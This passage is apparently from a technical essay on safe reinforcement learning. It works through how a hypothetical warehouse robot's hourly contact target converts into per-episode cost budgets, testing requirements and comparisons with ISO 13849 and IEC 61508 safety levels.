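where T is the episode's duration, δ the step length, σ² the smallest variance of the policy's random choices, and c a lower limit on how much the total reward varies when the random part of the actions stays the same. Going from 20 to 100 decisions a second raises this minimum fivefold. If the actual variance rises as much, the designer needs five times as many episodes for an equally good estimate, and each episode has five times as many steps. That is 25 times as many decisions. Standard ways of reducing the variance help, but Park and colleagues expect it to keep growing as steps shrink.

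Algorithms that learn the value of each action have a different problem. When an action lasts only a hundredth of a second, a bad choice that is corrected immediately barely changes the total reward, so the estimated values of all actions become nearly equal. A cost critic has the same problem when it must learn whether braking now is safer than braking one step later. One remedy is to divide the difference between an action's value and the average value by the step length, which keeps the differences large enough to learn from.

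A higher violation rate after a change of frequency may therefore come from poorer training instead of the frequency. To separate the two effects, the designer can train several policies at each frequency and run them for the same number of hours in the same simulated building. The simulator should check for violations at the same fixed interval for every policy, because checking only when the controller acts would catch more brief violations at the higher frequency.

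A few violations are enough to tell whether the rate is constant per hour or per decision. Suppose two equally long tests, one at 20 decisions a second and one at 100, produce 20 independent violations in total. If the hourly rates are equal, the chance that 15 or more occur at the higher frequency is 2%. If the hourly rate is proportional to the frequency, the chance is 90%. A clear majority at the lower frequency would point to late reactions. But at a hazard rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, collecting 20 violations would take about 20 million hours, so the designer has to make the hazards more common, as the satellite-receiver tests do. Sending more people into the robot's path reveals the effect of late reactions, while measuring errors per decision requires a separate test with more frequent sensor faults.

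## A warehouse robot: one hourly target carried through to a training budget

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries shelves. Its owner accepts an average of 10⁻⁶ dangerous contacts with people per operating hour. People come within the robot's reach 12 times an hour for 30 seconds each, and it can hurt somebody only during these encounters. The designer wants to train the robot's policy on episodes of one encounter each, at 20 decisions a second, and needs a cost budget per episode.

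The designer first has to define a dangerous contact. ISO 10218-2, a 2025 standard for industrial robot installations, limits the force and pressure of contacts between robots and people. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the standard distinguishes contacts that clamp a body part from those that only push it away. The designer could count only contacts above such a limit, which would exclude brushing against a sleeve.

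### Comparing the target with machinery standards

Machine builders usually work with the performance levels (PLs) of the ISO 13849 standard, which run from a to e, with e the strictest. According to Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, PL d covers 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and PL c covers 10⁻⁶ to just under 3×10⁻⁶. The owner's target is on the boundary between the two.

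PL d is a common requirement for similar machines. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) explains that driverless trucks need it for braking control and the system that detects people. ISO's (2026) draft of the standard's new edition also covers autonomous mobile robots. For industrial robots, PL d or SIL 2 is the default for a protective stop, though designers may choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment.

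These levels limit how often a safety function fails, but the owner's target limits contacts, so a robot with PL d brakes and sensors may still miss the target. Even a working detector cannot prevent a collision with somebody who steps out half a metre ahead. TÜV Rheinland lists people stepping sideways into a truck's path as outside the standard's scope, and they may account for much of the risk among high shelves.

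The required PL also depends on how often people are exposed. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, counts exposure as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or are in it for more than a twentieth of the operating time. This robot exceeds both limits, because it encounters people every five minutes and has people nearby a tenth of the time. For a serious injury that people have some chance of avoiding, frequent exposure raises the requirement from PL c to PL d.

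Starting from PL d and then allowing ten times as many failures because people are nearby only a tenth of the time would therefore count exposure twice. The owner's target covers contacts over all operating hours and hasn't already been adjusted for exposure, so the designer can assign the whole target to the encounters.

### From an hour to an encounter

Twelve 30-second encounters take up six minutes, or a tenth of an hour. All the permitted contacts fall within that tenth, so the hazard rate during encounters can be 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. Each encounter lasts 1/120 of an hour, so its budget is 10⁻⁵/120 = 8.3×10⁻⁸ contacts, or one contact in 12 million encounters. Dividing the hourly target by the 12 encounters gives the same result. At such low rates, the exponential formula gives practically the same number for the probability of a contact.

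A training episode of one encounter gets this whole budget. Multiplying the hourly target by the episode's 30 seconds would give 8.3×10⁻⁹, which is ten times too strict because it would assign nine tenths of the permitted contacts to times when nobody is within reach.

If the designer adds 30 seconds of driving through an empty aisle, the episode is twice as long but still has one encounter, so its budget stays the same. Multiplying either hourly rate by the new length gives the wrong answer:

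| Episode | Correct budget | 10⁻⁶ per hour × length | 10⁻⁵ per hour × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter, 30 seconds | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 8.3×10⁻⁹ | 8.3×10⁻⁸ |
| Same, plus 30 seconds of empty aisle | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 1.7×10⁻⁸ | 1.7×10⁻⁷ |
| Same, plus 4.5 minutes of empty aisle | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 8.3×10⁻⁷ |

The hourly target works in the last row because one encounter every five minutes is the mix the robot meets in real use. For any other mix, the designer should count encounters:

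d = λ × (encounters per episode)/(encounters per hour)

This budget does not limit how many encounters the robot has. A policy that takes a shortcut past the packing stations might meet 20 people an hour instead of 12, and hourly contacts would rise in proportion even if it handled each encounter equally well. The designer should therefore measure the encounter rate with the trained policy, and measure it again if the routes change.

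### Targets per demand and targets per hour

The two ways of calculating the budget correspond to two general formulas. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use both for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. For brief situations that call for a reaction, they multiply how often the situation arises by the probability of a wrong reaction. For situations that last, they multiply the share of driving time by the failure rate during it. For the warehouse robot the two agree:

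12 × 8.3×10⁻⁸ = 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Werling and colleagues also multiply by the probabilities that a wrong reaction causes a collision and that the collision causes an injury. In one illustrative example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. Failing to react always causes a collision, and one in ten of these collisions is fatal. To stay within 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail to react in at most 10⁻⁹/(0.02 × 0.1) = 5×10⁻⁷ of these situations. If the warehouse owner's target counted injuries instead of dangerous contacts, the robot's budget would need a similar correction.

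IEC 61508 sets SIL 2 at 10⁻³ to 10⁻² failures per demand for rarely needed functions and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for frequently used ones. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* notes that the two scales agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year. The warehouse robot has 120,000 encounters in 10,000 hours, so even the strictest SIL 2 value per demand, 10⁻³, would permit 0.012 contacts an hour, or one every 83 hours. The robot's 8.3×10⁻⁸ per encounter is 120 times lower than the lowest value in IEC 61508's per-demand table, although it comes from an hourly target at the edge of SIL 2.

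Multiplying by the number of demands suits a policy that misjudges one encounter and handles the next correctly. It fails for a broken part that stays broken. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, considers a safety function that breaks once in 25 years on average and has a test every year. A fault remains hidden for about six months, so the function is out of order 2% of the time. With 100 demands a year, multiplication would predict two accidents a year from something that breaks only once in 25 years. King's corrected formula is

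hazard rate = failure rate × (1 − exp(−n/2))

where n is the expected number of demands between tests. When n is large, the hazard rate equals the failure rate. With 12 encounters an hour and a test every 24 operating hours, n is 288, so somebody will almost certainly need the robot's brakes before a mechanic finds the fault. If the brakes and sensors together fail dangerously 5×10⁻⁷ times an hour, they use up half the owner's target, and the policy's budget falls to 4.2×10⁻⁸ per encounter. The calculations below leave the whole target to the policy.

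The choice of table can also change the required level. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, point out that the process-industry standard IEC 61511 allows either measure for functions needed more than once a year but gives no guidance on choosing between them. In their example of a gas-relief system, going from 2 to 20 demands a year tightens the per-demand limit from 5×10⁻³ to 5×10⁻⁴, raising the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3, while the hourly limit stays the same.

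IEC 61508 defines the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the share of time in which a function is unavailable. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, this is zero for software that always restarts before the next demand, however often it gives a wrong answer. The robot's 8.3×10⁻⁸ is a limit on wrong actions per encounter, so the designer should not report it as a PFD.

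### The cost limit in the training software

If each contact adds a cost of 1 only when it begins, the limit is 8.3×10⁻⁸ per episode, regardless of the decision rate. If every step of a contact adds a cost of 1, the designer has to multiply that limit by the contact's length in steps. A half-second contact lasts 10 steps at 20 decisions a second, so the limit becomes 8.3×10⁻⁷. At 100 decisions a second, it lasts 50 steps and the limit becomes 4.2×10⁻⁶.

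These limits apply to undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, 20 decisions a second and contacts equally likely at any of the 600 steps, the limit for a single charge would be about 1.4×10⁻⁸.

Such a small number is hard to use in training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an algorithm has to estimate expected cost from a finite number of episodes. If it averages over batches of 10,000, a policy exactly on budget would have a contact in about one batch in 1,200. That batch would have an average cost of 10⁻⁴, or 1,200 times the limit, and the others would have zero. PPO-Lagrangian would lower its penalty weight slightly after each clean batch and raise it by about 1,200 times as much after the one with a contact. The changes balance over the long run, but each cycle takes 12 million episodes, or 100,000 hours of simulated encounters.

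The designer can get more information from each batch by making difficult encounters more common, as the satellite-receiver tests do with faults. Suppose one encounter in six happens at a blind corner, and the policy has contacts in 5×10⁻⁷ of those encounters and in no others. Its average over all encounters is 8.3×10⁻⁸, which is on budget. If half the training episodes take place at corners, the average rises to 2.5×10⁻⁷, and the policy appears to have three times the allowed contact rate. Multiplying the cost by 1/3 in corner episodes and by 5/3 in the others restores the correct average.

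### How much testing the target requires

As calculated earlier, showing with 95% confidence that a hazard rate is below λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours, or 3 million operating hours for the owner's target. Episode length doesn't matter, as long as the mix of encounters and empty driving matches real use.

Testing only encounters reduces the total to 3/10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours, or 36 million encounters. A hundred robots working around the clock in real warehouses would still take 3.4 years, because they would have to wait for people to appear. Testing only encounters therefore saves time only in simulation or staged tests, where one encounter can immediately follow another.

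The result also depends on the encounter rate. If the real rate is 24 an hour, the same 36 million clean encounters support only a limit of 2×10⁻⁶ contacts per hour. The rate is much easier to measure than the risk. A week of continuous logging would record about 2,000 encounters, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5% if people arrive independently. But a week logged in a quiet period, such as February, would underestimate the rate in a busier one, such as December.

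Some published estimates use less evidence. After a test without failures, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure rate as one divided by the number of hours, so a million failure-free hours give the target rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. This estimate averages the rates that remain plausible. Under the same assumptions, the true rate still has a 37% chance of being above the target. Reducing that chance to 5% takes the full 3 million hours.

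If one contact occurs during the test, the standard formula for counts requires 4.7 million hours in total for 95% confidence. But if the designer plans for 3 million hours and extends the test only after a contact, a robot exactly at the target rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares assessors who hold different beliefs before testing. They all need the same amount of failure-free evidence at first, but after one failure they need different additional amounts, and for one of them no amount is enough.

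Retraining until a policy passes also weakens the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that developers may already have tuned a system to pass such a test. If 20 policies all have exactly the target rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Werling and colleagues recommend keeping the test data away from the development team.

The test must also record every failure and match the conditions of later use. Hidden software dependencies make that match hard to check. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, describes a developer who had assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A warehouse robot could similarly depend on the building's Wi-Fi, and millions of hours of simulation with a perfect network would not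 reveal it.

A second layer of protection can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Werling and colleagues describe a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If their failures are independent, the car misses about one pedestrian in 90,000. It would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate by testing the whole car.

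The warehouse robot could have a separate laser scanner that stops it whenever it gets too close to somebody. If the policy and the scanner each failed independently in one encounter out of 3,500, together they would meet the target. Each would need only about 10,400 failure-free encounters, or 87 hours, to show with 95% confidence that it meets its own limit. Training would also be easier, because the designer could assign a cost to each scanner intervention, and a batch of 10,000 episodes would contain about three.

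The weakest assumption is that the two layers fail independently. If both fail in one encounter in 10 million, perhaps because somebody is lying on the floor in dark clothes, those failures alone exceed the budget, and a sample of 10,400 encounters would almost certainly not include one. Werling and colleagues train their sensors on separate data sets to make shared failures less likely, but they acknowledge that such failures are too rare to measure easily.

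### When an assumption is wrong by a factor of two

The table shows the correct cost limit per episode when one fact differs from the original example. A "single charge" is a cost of 1 per contact, and a "step charge" is a cost of 1 for every step a contact lasts.

| Change | Limit with a single charge | Limit with a step charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 8.3×10⁻⁷ |
| Target of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour | 1.7×10⁻⁷ | 1.7×10⁻⁶ |
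| 24 encounters an hour | 4.2×10⁻⁸ | 4.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Half of all contacts happen outside encounters | 4.2×10⁻⁸ | 4.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Two encounters per episode | 1.7×10⁻⁷ | 1.7×10⁻⁶ |
| Encounters last 60 seconds, still 12 an hour | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 8.3×10⁻⁷ |
| Contacts last one second | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 1.7×10⁻⁶ |
| 40 decisions a second | 8.3×10⁻⁸ | 1.7×10⁻⁶ |

The length of an encounter doesn't affect its budget because the designer counted the encounters. If the designer knew only that people are nearby a tenth of the time, they would need the length to work out how many encounters happen in an hour. Encounters of 60 seconds would happen six times an hour, and each would get a budget of 1.7×10⁻⁷.

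Errors can also multiply. If encounters are twice as frequent and contacts half as long as the designer assumed, a step-charge limit of 8.3×10⁻⁷ permits four times the target rate.

To recover the hourly rate from a published budget, a reader can reverse the calculation:

λ = d/(cost per contact) × (encounters per hour)/(encounters per episode)

For the robot at 100 decisions a second with a step charge, this gives 4.2×10⁻⁶/50 × 12/1 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. A report should therefore give these facts beside the budget:

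- what counts as a dangerous event, and whether it costs 1 once or at every step
- the average length of an event and the control frequency, if every step has a cost
- whether the budget limits a plain total, a discounted total (with the discount factor) or a probability
- what counts as an encounter, and how many an average episode contains
- how many encounters the system has per operating hour in real use, and where that figure comes from
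- whether training makes some encounters more common than they really are, and how the cost corrects for it
- whether an episode ends at the first event
- how much of the hourly target the designer has set aside for hardware failures and for dangers outside the episodes
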